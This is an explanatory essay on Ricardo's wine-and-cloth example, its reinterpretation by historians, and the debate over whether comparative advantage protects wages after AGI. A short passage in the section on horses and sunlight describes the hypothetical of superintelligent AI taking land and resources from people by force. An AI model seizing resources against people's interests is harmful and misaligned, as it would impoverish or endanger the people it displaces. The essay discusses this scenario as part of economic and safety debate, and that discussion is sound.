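# Ricardo's wine-and-cloth example and whether comparative advantage would protect human wages after AGI

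## Ricardo's example of 1817 and the lesson textbooks drew from it

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two producers can both gain by specialising and trading, even if one of them is better at making everything. The British political economist David Ricardo (1772–1823) illustrated it in 1817 with what became the standard example, in which England trades cloth for Portuguese wine. The principle now also comes up in debates about whether people would still earn a living if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every kind of paid work that people do, did all of it better than they do.

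### The passage in chapter 7

The example fills a few paragraphs of *On Foreign Trade*, the seventh chapter of Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ricardo first argues that the rule governing the relative value of goods within a country does not govern trade between countries. In his theory, goods within a country exchange roughly in proportion to the labour needed to make them. If a coat takes twice as much labour as a hat, it trades for about two hats. If it traded for three, producers would switch from hats to coats until the price fell. This happens only where people and capital can move. Ricardo writes that if profits were higher in Yorkshire than in London, capital would speedily move to Yorkshire and level them. But if profits were higher in Holland, Spain or Russia than in England, English capital and population would not necessarily follow. So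 the wine Portugal trades for English cloth need not take the same amount of labour to make as the cloth.

Ricardo supposes that making the cloth in England takes the labour of 100 men for a year, and that making the wine there would take 120. England therefore does better to make cloth and trade it for wine. In Portugal the wine would take only 80 men for a year, and the cloth 90. Although Portugal could make the cloth with ten fewer men than England, it still gains by importing it, because capital used to make wine brings in more cloth through trade than the same capital would produce by weaving.

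In Ricardo's example, England gives the product of 100 men's work for the product of 80 men's work. He says such an exchange could not happen between Englishmen, but the produce of 100 Englishmen may go for that of 80 Portuguese, 60 Russians or 120 East Indians, because capital does not move easily between countries. He grants that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do best if Portugal made both the wine and the cloth, and English capital and labour moved there to make the cloth. This does not happen, he says, because owners fear for capital that is out of their sight, and most people dislike leaving home to live under "a strange government and new laws". Ricardo adds that he would be sorry to see those feelings weaken.

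In *David Ricardo's Discovery of Comparative Advantage* (2002), Ruffin counted 973 words on comparative advantage in the chapter, of which 485 concern the immobility of labour and capital. Ruffin also points to a footnote in which Ricardo moves from countries to individuals. Two men can both make shoes and hats, and one is better at both, by a fifth in hats and by a third in shoes. Ricardo suggests that both gain if the better man makes only shoes and the other only hats. Applying the principle to workers within a single economy extends this footnote.

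### The textbook version

Textbooks present the four numbers as unit labour coefficients, the labour needed to make one unit of each good. Most historians of economics now reject this reading of Ricardo, but the arithmetic still works as a model.

| | Labour for one unit of cloth | Labour for one unit of wine | Wine given up to make one unit of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 men for a year | 120 men for a year | 100/120 = 0.83 units |
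| Portugal | 90 men for a year | 80 men for a year | 90/80 = 1.125 units |

Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods because it can make each with fewer resources than England. The last column shows the opportunity cost of cloth, which is the value of the best alternative given up to make it. The hundred Englishmen who weave a unit of cloth could have made 0.83 units of wine instead, while the ninety Portuguese who weave the same amount could have made 1.125. Cloth has a lower opportunity cost in England, so England has the comparative advantage in cloth, and by the same reasoning Portugal has it in wine. With two goods, a country cannot have the lower opportunity cost in both, even if it can make both with fewer resources.

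The terms of trade are the amount of one good that exchanges for a given amount of the other. If a unit of cloth trades for between 0.83 and 1.125 units of wine, England gets more wine by selling cloth than by making wine, and Portugal gets more cloth by selling wine than by making cloth. If the goods trade one for one, England obtains a unit of wine with the labour of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal obtains a unit of cloth with the labour of 80 instead of 90.

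The saving also shows up as extra goods. Suppose each country starts in autarky, producing everything for itself, and makes one unit of cloth and one of wine. This takes 220 Englishmen and 170 Portuguese. Now let all the Englishmen weave and all the Portuguese make wine. Without working harder or learning anything new, they produce 2.2 units of cloth and 2.125 of wine in total, up from two of each. After they swap one unit of cloth for one of wine, England has 1.2 units of cloth and one of wine, and Portugal has one of cloth and 1.125 of wine.

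Much of this presentation comes from the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill. In his essay *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations* (1844), he wrote that trade depends on differences in comparative rather than absolute cost. He then asked how the two countries divide the gain, which he thought Ricardo had not addressed. In his example, England and Germany trade broadcloth and linen. Ten yards of cloth take as much labour to make as 15 yards of linen in England and 20 in Germany, so they must trade for between 15 and 20 yards of linen, with demand determining the exact rate. If they trade for 18, England gains three yards on every 15 and Germany saves two on every 20. If they trade for only 15, Germany takes the whole gain. Mill thought this could happen, for instance if Germans wanted a fixed quantity of cloth and would take no more at any price. He expected the division to be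 unequal much more often than equal.

Ruffin holds Mill responsible for turning Ricardo's numbers into labour per unit. The change was complete by the 1930s. In *Ricardo's comparative advantage vs. "Ricardian" model*, Morales Meoqui (2013) quotes the trade theorists Gottfried Haberler and Jacob Viner, who both present the 100, 120, 90 and 80 as the labour needed to produce a single unit. The American economist Paul Samuelson then made the example famous outside trade theory. In 1969 he called the figures "four magic numbers" and told a story about the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who had once challenged him to name a proposition in the social sciences that was both true and non-trivial. Morales Meoqui (2023) recounts in *The Demystification of David Ricardo's Famous Four Numbers* that Samuelson took some thirty years to come up with comparative advantage as his answer.

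### What the numbers imply for pay

So far the model has dealt in cloth and wine. It also has consequences for wages, and these matter more for the question about AGI. Suppose that labour is the only cost and that competition pushes each price down to that cost. A unit of English cloth then sells for 100 times the English yearly wage, and a unit of Portuguese wine for 80 times the Portuguese wage. If cloth and wine exchange one for one, those two sums are equal, and the English wage is 80/100, or 0.8, of the Portuguese wage. More generally, if a unit of cloth fetches *p* units of wine,

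English wage ÷ Portuguese wage = 0.8 × *p*

Since *p* must lie between 0.83 and 1.125, the English wage must lie between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the Portuguese wage. Ruffin states the general rule that the relative wage lies between the two countries' productivity ratios for the two goods, which here are 80/120 for wine and 90/100 for cloth.

If English workers earned more than nine-tenths of the Portuguese wage, cloth would be cheaper to make in Portugal despite England's comparative advantage in it, and England would have nothing to sell. If they earned less than two-thirds, English wine would undercut Portuguese wine as well, and buyers would want both goods from England. In either case, wages would have to move until each country had something to sell. England, the less productive country, could then sell its cloth because its labour was cheaper.

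Both countries' workers are still better off than they would be without trade. When a unit of cloth trades for a unit of wine, an English worker's yearly wage buys as much cloth as before and a fifth more wine, while a Portuguese worker's buys as much wine as before and an eighth more cloth. But the English worker continues to earn a fifth less than the Portuguese worker, and more specialisation would not close the gap.

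If Portugal became ten times as productive, cloth would take nine men there and wine eight. Opportunity costs would not change (9/8 is still 1.125), so under comparative advantage England would still make cloth and Portugal would still make wine. But absolute productivity limits relative wages, and the English wage would have to lie between about 7 and 9 per cent of the Portuguese wage. England would probably be too small to supply all the cloth that a much richer Portugal wanted, so Portugal would make some of its own. Cloth would then trade for 1.125 units of wine, the best terms England can get, which would put the English wage at 9 per cent of the Portuguese. English workers could buy as much as before, and perhaps a little more wine, but they would be very poor relative to the Portuguese.

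### No loss compared with autarky

The theorem shows only that a country that trades does no worse than it would without trade, because it can always refuse the exchange and make both goods itself. At the edge of the range, as in Mill's case of 10 yards for 15, trade leaves it no better or worse off.

The comparison with autarky matters because a country that trades can still end up worse off than it was the year before. A few pages after the four numbers, Ricardo describes such a case, in which England discovers a better way of making wine. Although nothing has changed in Portugal, it stops exporting wine and, after some movement of gold, stops importing cloth too. On the textbook reading, if the labour for a unit of English wine fell from 120 men to about 89, the two countries' opportunity costs would be equal and trade would not be worthwhile. Portugal would return to autarky and lose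 all its gains from trade because England's technique had improved, which is consistent with the theorem.

It also does not guarantee a minimum standard of living. Ruffin writes that every country has a place in world markets, however poor its circumstances of production, but adds in brackets that real income must be high enough for people to survive on. England and Portugal clearly met that condition. But if a country could not feed its people without trade, being no worse off with trade may still leave them without enough to live on.

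Morales Meoqui's 2013 paper lists three assumptions that the textbook model needs and that he does not find in Ricardo: labour per unit stays constant however much a country makes, transport costs nothing, and labour and capital move smoothly between industries at home. Economists have relaxed some of these. It is harder to give up the assumption Ricardo spent half the passage on, that each side keeps its own labour and resources and the other side cannot take them over or convert them to its own use. Portugal cannot, for example, take over English workers or turn English fields into its own vineyards when wine is more profitable.

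It is unclear how strictly this condition must hold. Ruffin points to work by Murray Kemp and Ronald Jones in the 1960s, which showed that the basic result still holds in a model where capital moves freely between countries and labour does not. So Ricardo may have worried more than he needed to about the movement of capital alone. But if everything a country needs for production can leave, the people who stay behind can no longer fall back on autarky, because they lack the means to produce what they produced before.

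### "On Machinery"

In 1821, four years after the wine-and-cloth example, Ricardo added chapter 31, "On Machinery", to the third edition of the *Principles*. It describes a case in which workers do lose the resources that had supported them. In his *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* (1951), the economist Piero Sraffa calls it the "most revolutionary change" in that edition. Economists cited the chapter again in the 2026 debate about AI.

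Until then Ricardo had believed that labour-saving machinery was good for every class, apart from some trouble while people changed jobs. He explains in the chapter that he had reasoned that machines make goods cheaper, and that the capital that used to pay the displaced workers would still exist, so its owner would hire them to make something else. He had said as much in Parliament in 1819. He had also persuaded his follower J. R. McCulloch, who had just defended the doctrine in print when Ricardo abandoned it. McCulloch complained bitterly, and Ricardo replied that his new conclusions were as demonstrable as the truths of geometry.

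His example concerns a capitalist who farms and makes necessaries with a capital of £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and implements and £13,000 goes on wages. In an ordinary year the workers produce food and necessaries worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit, and the remaining £13,000 pays the next year's wages. Then one year he sets half his men to build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and food and necessaries worth only £7,500. He is as rich as before, since his buildings, machine and goods are together worth £22,000, which equals his original capital plus his usual profit. But once he has consumed that profit, only £5,500 remains for wages.

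From then on, a smaller workforce with the machine needs to produce only £7,500 a year, enough to replace the £5,500 and yield the £2,000. The gross produce has halved from £15,000 to £7,500 and the wage fund has fallen by more than half, but the owner's income is unchanged, so he has no reason to care about the difference. Ricardo now thought he had been wrong to assume that whenever the net income of landlords and capitalists grew, the gross produce that supports workers would grow too. He concluded that the labouring class's hostility to machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error".

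The example does not explain why the owner would build a machine that leaves his profit unchanged. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, worked out assumptions under which the numbers hold exactly. In their version, the machine suits only one quality of land, which is not the worst in use. The owner expects an extra profit, but the landlord then captures it as higher rent. The effect on jobs depends on how the landlord spends that rent. If it rises by £8,250 or more and he spends it on a luxury made by labour alone, the new jobs make up for all those lost on the farm. If making the luxury also takes fixed capital, they may not. Freni and Salvadori grant that these assumptions are strong, but argue that they serve to isolate the effect and do not show that it is rare.

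Ricardo adds a second case, with horses. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that he would get a larger crop if he gave the food of fifty of them to horses instead. He makes the switch, and the fifty men become redundant unless his income rises enough to employ them as well. In the example of England and Portugal, the English keep their own land and tools and can fall back on them whatever the Portuguese do, but on the farm the horses are fed with food that used to go to the men.

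Ricardo opposed discouraging machinery. He thought that inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings, and that cheaper goods would help owners save more and in time hire more. He also thought that a country which refused machines would drive its capital abroad, and that this capital would then employ no one at home. He argued that capital that stayed must always create a demand for some labour, because men have to build machines and "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", whereas AGI, as defined above, could both build and operate them.

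## What the four numbers mean: the reinterpretation from Sraffa to Morales Meoqui

In a short note of 1930, Piero Sraffa, who later edited Ricardo's works, argued that the four numbers give the labour needed to produce all the cloth that England ships to Portugal and all the wine that comes back, rather than the labour per unit, which is the textbook view. The Japanese economist Kenzo Yukizawa published the same interpretation in 1974, but few economists took it up until Ruffin proposed it again in 2002. Historians usually call it the Sraffa–Ruffin reading, a name that comes from Maneschi's *The true meaning of David Ricardo's four magic numbers* (2004).

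### Whole shipments

Ricardo does not say how much cloth or wine changes hands. If the numbers are for whole shipments, his remark that England gives the product of 100 men's labour for the product of 80 men's labour follows directly. If they are for single units, the remark is true only when one unit of cloth trades for one unit of wine.

The order of Ricardo's argument also supports this reading. He concludes that England should export cloth and import wine before he gives either number for Portugal. If 100 men make the cloth that England trades for the wine, and the wine would take 120 men to make at home, he doesn't need Portugal's numbers to reach that conclusion. The trade theorist John Chipman called it a non sequitur in 1965. It would be one if the numbers were unit costs, because England could not tell whether to trade without knowing the price. Ruffin replied that Chipman had overlooked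 that Ricardo starts from the terms of trade.

At least one early reader understood the numbers in this way. George Grote, a London banker later known as a historian of Greece, sent Ricardo an essay on foreign trade in March 1819. Gehrke (2024), in *George Grote's manuscript essay on "Foreign trade"*, published it with an earlier draft, in which Grote notes that his labour figures cover the full amounts of the two goods the countries trade. Grote had breakfast with Ricardo and James Mill the day after he finished the essay. Because no record survives of what they thought of it, and Grote got other parts of the theory wrong, he is better evidence of how a contemporary read the chapter than of what Ricardo meant.

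An invented case shows the difference. Suppose England sends 50 rolls of cloth and receives 25 pipes (large casks) of wine.

| | Labour per roll of cloth | Labour per pipe of wine | Wine given up to make one roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100/50 = 2 | 120/25 = 4.8 | 0.42 pipes |
| Portugal | 90/50 = 1.8 | 80/25 = 3.2 | 0.56 pipes |

A roll of cloth trades for half a pipe of wine, which is more than England's opportunity cost of a roll and less than Portugal's. The same would be true for other quantities, because England's opportunity cost of cloth is always 100/120 of the trading price and Portugal's is always 90/80 of it. The textbook table is therefore still correct if "one unit" means one shipment, in which case the goods trade one for one by definition.

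Calculating what each country would produce in autarky is less safe. Fratini (2025), in *Prezzi monetari e commercio bilanciato nella teoria del commercio internazionale di Ricardo*, points out that without trade the two countries would make different amounts of each good, which would change the labour needed per unit unless returns were constant. Ricardo had no reason to assume constant returns, since his theory of rent depends on farmers moving to worse land as output grows. Gehrke sees an advantage here, because comparing 100 with 120 shows that England gains whether or not returns are constant.

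### Subtraction and the terms of trade

Maneschi showed that each country's gain now follows by subtraction. England saves the labour of 120 − 100 = 20 men for a year, and Portugal saves that of 90 − 80 = 10. Neither calculation requires assuming a price or knowing the other country's costs. In a later article, *How would David Ricardo have taught the principle of comparative advantage?*, Maneschi gives an equivalent measure for constant returns, which is the number of extra workers a country would need to make for itself everything it consumes under trade. For England, that number is 20.

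On the textbook reading, the subtraction works only if one unit of cloth trades for one unit of wine. If a unit of cloth traded for 0.9 units of wine, England would give the labour of 100 men for wine that would have taken 108 men to make at home, a gain of 8. Portugal would give the labour of 72 men for cloth that would have taken 90, a gain of 18.

Sraffa's note defended Ricardo on this point. John Stuart Mill had complained that Ricardo wrote as if each country gained the whole difference between the two countries' comparative costs. Sraffa replied that Ricardo's numbers give separate gains of 20 and 10. It was Mill's father, James Mill, who had made the mistake, in the first two editions of his *Elements of Political Economy*.

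The Sraffa–Ruffin reading also weakens the younger Mill's other complaint, that Ricardo left the terms of trade undetermined. The example starts from an exchange already under way, so it has a price, even though Ricardo does not state it. Bhering and Serrano (2019), in *There is no room*, quote the historian of economics Gilbert Faccarello's objection that this price is "assumed, not explained", and they try to explain it. Buyers in each country demand a certain quantity of the imported good at its natural price, meaning its cost of production including ordinary profit. If exporters send less than that quantity, the price rises above cost, profits in the trade rise, and capital moves in until supply matches demand. The terms of trade are then the ratio of the two quantities demanded, which in the invented case is 25 pipes to 50 rolls.

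This works only if the quantities demanded do not respond to the terms of trade. Mill treated fixed demand as a special case, but Bhering and Serrano assume it as a rule. Fratini uses the same assumption to complete a model of Ricardo's theory, but doubts that it fits well with the gold flows that are supposed to balance trade. Ricardo did supply a price, but economists still disagree about what sets it.

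### What survives

Ruffin insisted that the correction does not change the modern theorem. Morales Meoqui suspects that economists accepted the correction from Ruffin, after ignoring it in Sraffa and Yukizawa, because of this reassurance. Ruffin was right about the theorem, because both countries' totals refer to the same shipments, and dividing them by the quantities shipped leaves the comparison between the countries unchanged. The logic also extends beyond two countries, since each country need only compare its own costs with the price it faces. Bernhofen's *On the Magic Behind David Ricardo's Four Mystical Numbers* (2007) applies it to any number of goods, factors and countries.

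The rule about wages is less secure as an account of Ricardo. Ruffin's modern statement ties relative wages to productivity, which is how the English wage came to lie between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the Portuguese. Gehrke objected in an article of 2015 that Ricardo's own theory has no such link, and Fratini restates the model he used. Workers receive a fixed amount of corn, which does not enter foreign trade. If a unit of corn takes *l* years of labour to grow, and a year's wage is *d* units of corn, the profit rate *r* is given by

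1 + *r* = 1 ÷ (*l* × *d*)

Productivity in cloth and wine does not appear in this equation, so England could be the less productive country in both and still pay the higher real wage. For the same reason, trade in cloth and wine would not change the profit rate in either country. The limits on relative wages depend on the textbook assumption that wages are the only cost. If employers also earn a profit, the limits apply to wages and profits combined.

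Ricardo's footnote about the two men who make shoes and hats also depends on a difference in pay. Gehrke observes that if both men earned the same daily wage, the better man would produce both goods more cheaply, and nobody would have a reason to buy from the other. For both to find work, the better man must earn between 20 per cent more, his lead in hats, and 33 per cent more, his lead in shoes. Within that range, his shoes are cheaper than the other man's but his hats are more expensive. If he earned more than that, both his goods would be more expensive. Ricardo seems to have taken this difference in pay for granted.

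Grote had raised a similar problem about regions. He wrote that if Cornwall were better than Devonshire at making both goods, capital would leave Devonshire for Cornwall and the two would not trade. Gehrke concludes that if capital can move freely between countries, a country may be unable to compete in any good, as some later models in the classical tradition show. This is less comforting than the Kemp and Jones result on mobile capital.

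### Discovery and priority

Ruffin uses three letters to date the discovery to the first two weeks of October 1816. On 5 October Ricardo told Thomas Malthus that a problem about price and value was holding him up. On 11 October he apologised to Malthus for forgetting what day of the week it was. On 14 October he wrote to James Mill that he had been "beyond measure puzzled" by the law of price, had spent a full fortnight on it, and would now turn to taxation. Taxation is the subject of chapter 8, which follows the chapter on foreign trade.

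The letters do not describe the puzzle. Sraffa thought it was probably how a rise in wages could lower some prices. Gehrke rejected Ruffin's reconstruction in a 2015 article, and Morales Meoqui considers the refutation thorough. A reply from James Mill is firmer evidence. On 18 November 1816, after reading the manuscript, he listed among its "new propositions of the highest importance" that a country may do well to import goods which cost more to produce abroad than at home. Ricardo therefore had the idea by that autumn, even if it was not what puzzled him in October.

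Robert Torrens has a rival claim to the principle of comparative advantage. He wrote in 1815 that England might import Polish corn even if English land were better, because English capital would earn still more in manufacturing. Chipman gave him the main credit. Ruffin objects that Torrens never compared the two countries' costs in both goods. Torrens's conclusion would be wrong if Poland lagged less in manufacturing than in corn. He also did not say that labour and capital must stay in their home countries. In 1844 Torrens himself attributed the principle to Ricardo.

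### Morales Meoqui's stronger claim

Morales Meoqui accepts that the numbers describe shipments, but thinks economists still mistake their purpose. In his 2023 paper he argues that Ricardo meant them only to illustrate the proposition that opens the passage, which is that labour does not regulate the relative value of goods made in different countries. This is because profit rates differ between countries and capital does not move to equalise them. On this view, Ricardo was not measuring the gains from trade, and Maneschi's subtractions appear nowhere in the *Principles*. Morales Meoqui also argues that Ricardo used Adam Smith's rule for specialisation, which is to buy abroad whatever costs less there than at home, rather than proposing a new one. In *An Astonishing Turn in the Attribution Debate on the Law of Comparative Advantage*, he goes further and denies that the law belongs to Ricardo,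 Torrens or either of the Mills.

If Ricardo was applying Smith's rule, English cloth must have cost less than Portuguese cloth (with cost again including ordinary profit), although it took more labour. The proof first appeared in Morales Meoqui (2021), *Overcoming Absolute and Comparative Advantage*.

1. English cloth exchanges for Portuguese wine, so the two shipments cost the same.
2. In Portugal the cloth would take 90 men and the wine takes 80, so Portuguese cloth costs more than Portuguese wine.
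3. Portuguese cloth therefore costs more than English cloth.

He puts the two costs at £50.625 and £45, a ratio of 90 to 80. These are close to the prices Ricardo himself gives a few pages after the four numbers, which Fratini quotes as £45 for cloth in England and £50 in Portugal.

The first step requires both goods to sell at cost, without monopoly or temporary shortage, which Ricardo assumes. The second step requires cost to rise with labour inside Portugal. Morales Meoqui stresses that Ricardo thought this only approximately true, since goods that need more machinery or take longer to reach the market carry more profit. Wine that had to mature for several years might cost as much as cloth that took more men to make. Ricardo considered such deviations slight, and the gap between 80 and 90 leaves some room for them. The second step is therefore reasonable, but it does not follow from the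 numbers alone.

The proof does not need unequal profit rates, and its conclusion holds even without the Sraffa–Ruffin reading. On the textbook reading, Portugal gives up 1.125 units of wine to make a unit of cloth, so it buys English cloth only if it can get a unit for less wine than that. The conclusion is therefore that Portugal gains from the trade, which a defender of comparative advantage can accept. English cloth is also cheaper in money in the textbook model, because English wages are lower. The proof refutes the view that Portugal imports cloth that is more expensive in money than its own, but not the claim that Portugal imports cloth it could make with less labour than England.

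Morales Meoqui uses unequal profits to explain why the product of 100 Englishmen trades for that of 80 Portuguese. This exchange requires a year of Portuguese labour to bring in 25 per cent more, in wages and profit combined, than a year of English labour. He attributes the difference to higher Portuguese profits and infers that Portuguese wages were lower, because Ricardo held that profits rise when wages fall. If wages were equal, the only capital was a year's wages paid in advance, and English profits were 10 per cent, Portuguese profits would have to be 37.5 per cent. They would have to be higher still if Portuguese wages were lower, but the gap could be smaller if producers used much machinery. Ricardo's remark that the product of 100 Englishmen may also trade for that of 120 East Indians is harder to explain by profits alone. On the same assumptions, the East Indian employer would lose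 about 8 per cent, so wages there would have to be lower. In Gehrke's equation for international prices, both wages and profits can differ, so it covers all of Ricardo's cases.

Morales Meoqui also denies that Portugal was the more productive country. He argues that the numbers include the labour that went into tools, materials and buildings, so English weavers with better machines may have produced more per head than Portuguese ones. That may be true of the weavers, but the numbers measure total labour, and Portugal still needs less of it.

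Morales Meoqui's claim that the numbers' *sole* purpose was to illustrate the proposition about value is the hardest to accept. The text partly supports him, since Ricardo opens with that proposition and returns to it after the numbers. But in between, Ricardo also remarks that the exchange could take place even though Portugal could make the cloth with less labour. James Mill, the first reader whose opinion survives, singled out that point as new and important. Ricardo could have meant the example to show both.

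Other historians partly agree with him. Faccarello (2015), in *A calm investigation into Mr Ricardo's principles of international trade*, finds no significant difference between domestic and international exchange in Ricardo. Tabuchi (2018), in *Ricardo's Theory of Value and International Trade*, argues that cost of production governs prices in both, and that the gains from trade are an unplanned result of merchants pursuing their own profit.

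Few people have replied directly to Morales Meoqui. Gehrke mentions the "sole purpose" thesis in a footnote, saying only that if it is right, Grote's essay could count as an attempt to explain the same fact. The economist Robert Murphy, whose article on comparative advantage Morales Meoqui had criticised, accepted some of his points and rejected others in a Mises Institute podcast episode, *Was Ricardo's Comparative Advantage Really Different From What Adam Smith Said About Foreign Trade?* The Sraffa–Ruffin reading has much more support. Gehrke and Fratini both adopt it, although Gehrke would rather name it after Sraffa, Yukizawa and the Italian economist Sergio Parrinello, who reached it independently in 1973. Parrinello's *Some Notes on Foreign Trade* (2025) develops the reading's consequences by rewriting Sraffa's price equations for two economies whose trade must balance.

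## Whether scarce computing power protects human jobs: the debate since 2024

The argument about AI uses the textbook principle of comparative advantage and does not depend on how historians read Ricardo's numbers. Its best-known version comes from the economics blogger Noah Smith. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), which he reposted in 2026 with clarifications, he accepts that AI may one day do everything better than people but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's.

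### Smith's argument

1. AI may come to beat people at every task, which would leave them with no absolute advantage.
2. AI runs on compute, meaning computing capacity, and existing chips and data centres limit how much of it there is at any moment. People do not need compute to work.
3. Because compute is finite, using it for one task means giving up another. Its owners will put it to its most valuable uses.
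4. People do the rest, including work that AI would do better.

Smith calls the limit in the second step a producer-specific constraint because it applies to only one kind of producer. He compares it to the limit on a venture capitalist's time. The venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because an hour spent on deals is worth more than an hour spent on letters.

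In his main example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour and would produce less in any other job. Together they produce $2,200 an hour if the AI does the engineering and the human sees patients, but less than $1,200 if the AI sees patients and the human does something else. The human therefore works as the doctor, although the AI is five times better at it.

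What the doctor earns depends on the price of compute. If five appointments with her are worth as much as one with the AI, patients will pay her at most a fifth of the cost of the unit of compute that an AI appointment uses. When a unit costs $2,000, that limit is $400, but it has no effect because her appointment is worth only $200 to patients. If compute became so plentiful that the last unit used in engineering earned only $500, she could charge at most $100, and if it earned $50, at most $10. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, states the general rule that people do a task when their wage divided by their output is lower than the price of compute divided by AI's output.

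Smith expects pay to be high because AI would make society so rich. If income per head reached $10 million, he writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor. When readers objected that compute would become too cheap for his argument to work, he replied that abundance could never make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI produces more value, people spend the extra income, and demand for AI rises, so its opportunity cost goes up "without limit".

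He is right that abundance does not eliminate comparative advantage. If Portugal became ten times as productive in both wine and cloth, England would still make cloth, though for less than a tenth of the Portuguese wage. His claim about opportunity cost is weaker, because the total value that AI produces can grow while each additional unit of compute goes to a less valuable use. Opportunity cost keeps rising only if demand for compute grows faster than supply, which comparative advantage does not guarantee.

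### Turning energy into compute

Smith himself wrote that good jobs were possible, perhaps even likely, but not guaranteed. He worried about extreme inequality, and about people having to retrain repeatedly as their comparative advantage shifted. His most serious reservation was about energy, which people and AI both need. If making more compute took only energy, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. As precedents, he cited farm businesses that take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and cash-crop farming in India, which probably worsened a famine that killed millions there in the late 1800s.

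Smith thought governments would probably step in before people starved, but might not need to. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. Smith inferred that other bottlenecks, which do not affect people, limit compute.

The blogger Steve Newman questioned this in emails to Smith that month, published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. He asked why someone who cared only about output would not put everything into more chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. Farmland could become a solar farm, and the materials that maintain houses could go into robots. He also argued that Rock's law concerns the cost of a single factory, not how many the world can build, so firms could keep building the current generation of factories if the next one cost too much. Smith agreed that firms could do this, but said he did not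 know whether compute would absorb everything in the long run, because that depended on technology.

Newman and Smith agreed that people would have plenty of work if a natural limit, or a law restricting data centres' energy use, kept resources from flowing into ever more AI. Otherwise governments could share out wealth, for instance by nationalising natural resources. Without any of these, AI would impoverish many people, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI could replace every human skill. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit.

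This claim is narrower than the one in the essay, where how fast compute grew did not matter as long as the amount was finite. Engines replaced horses even though the number of engines was always finite.

### Horses and sunlight

In Ricardo's chapter on machinery, a farmer gives horses the food that had supported fifty men. In the debate about AI, people are in the position of the horses that motor vehicles replaced. Smith writes that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but that stables took up scarce urban land and caring for horses took people's time. Once there were cars, that land and time were worth more in other uses.

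The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader version of this objection in September 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He was answering people who thought that AIs far more capable than humans would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compared this to the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, about $77, which Arnault does not give to strangers just because he can afford to.

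Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's principle, but says it assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. It does not imply that people could pay for the sunlight by working. To do so, they would have to produce more with $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence could, and he thinks it would be odd if they did.

Suppose a plot of land can either feed one person, whose work is worth $50 a day, or power machines that produce $500 a day. The owner of the machines can outbid the person for the land. The person may well have a comparative advantage in some task, but its pay would not be enough to buy food.

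A reply on the forum LessWrong later that month argued that the theory does not apply to horses. Ricardo's countries can refuse to trade and live on what they make, but horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out. On this view, Europeans could have become richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but might have become richer still by taking their land.

Yudkowsky's argument and this reply are about AI taking resources by force, while Smith's is about AI driving up their prices. If AI companies bid up the price of farmland, a farmer who owns some can sell it and live well, while a worker who owns none pays more for food. An AI that can take the land by force is a danger to both of them.

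Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that people are unlikely to lose their work to AI as horses lost theirs to engines. Engines were roughly 100 times better than horses at everything horses did, and this uniform lead made the two close to perfect substitutes. AI's lead over people would vary from task to task. If it could do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, people could specialise in economics. He notes that even workers with and without college degrees are not perfect substitutes for each other.

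How much this helps again depends on what AI costs. If the AI in Tabarrok's example cost $10 an hour to run, a human software engineer could earn at most a cent an hour, but an economist could earn up to $5. If the AI did the work of 1,000 people in every job, nobody could earn more than a cent an hour. The AI's uneven abilities therefore help people a great deal, but the $5 limit would still fall if AI became cheaper.

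Tabarrok also points out that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital. Food has become far cheaper, yet farmers still make a living because a farmer with a tractor grows so much more. People also own the AIs, and he expects them to spend much of the proceeds on things other people provide, such as health care, restaurant service and handmade luxuries. By contrast, little of the extra income from mechanised farming and transport was spent on anything horses could offer.

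He concedes that higher wages are not guaranteed. More AI would let each worker produce more, but the price of what they produce could fall even faster. This happened to horses, whose work eventually became worth less than their upkeep. He describes two ways his argument could fail for people. Fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence might replace people in many jobs without bringing much other technical progress or large gains in income. Alternatively, virtual status goods that only AI can make might take up a large share of everyone's income. He thinks the robot scenario is unlikely, and says that neither scenario comes close to the destitution that others expect by default. He and his critics therefore agree that comparative advantage does not rule out very low wages, but disagree about how likely they are.

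### Barnett's model of wages

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. Someone can always find a job by accepting low enough pay, he writes, so the question is whether the pay exceeds the subsistence wage, the lowest on which a person can stay alive. His model is a standard production function:

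Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c

*Y* is total output, *A* the level of technology, *L* labour, *K* capital and *W* land. The exponents add up to one, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more unit of it:

wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b·W^c

AGI can do any work that people do, so Barnett counts it as an addition to *L*. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. If AGI multiplies labour by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls to 16 per cent of its old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage falls only to 63 per cent, entirely because the amount of land is fixed. Technology would have to improve by more than 58 per cent to prevent this drop.

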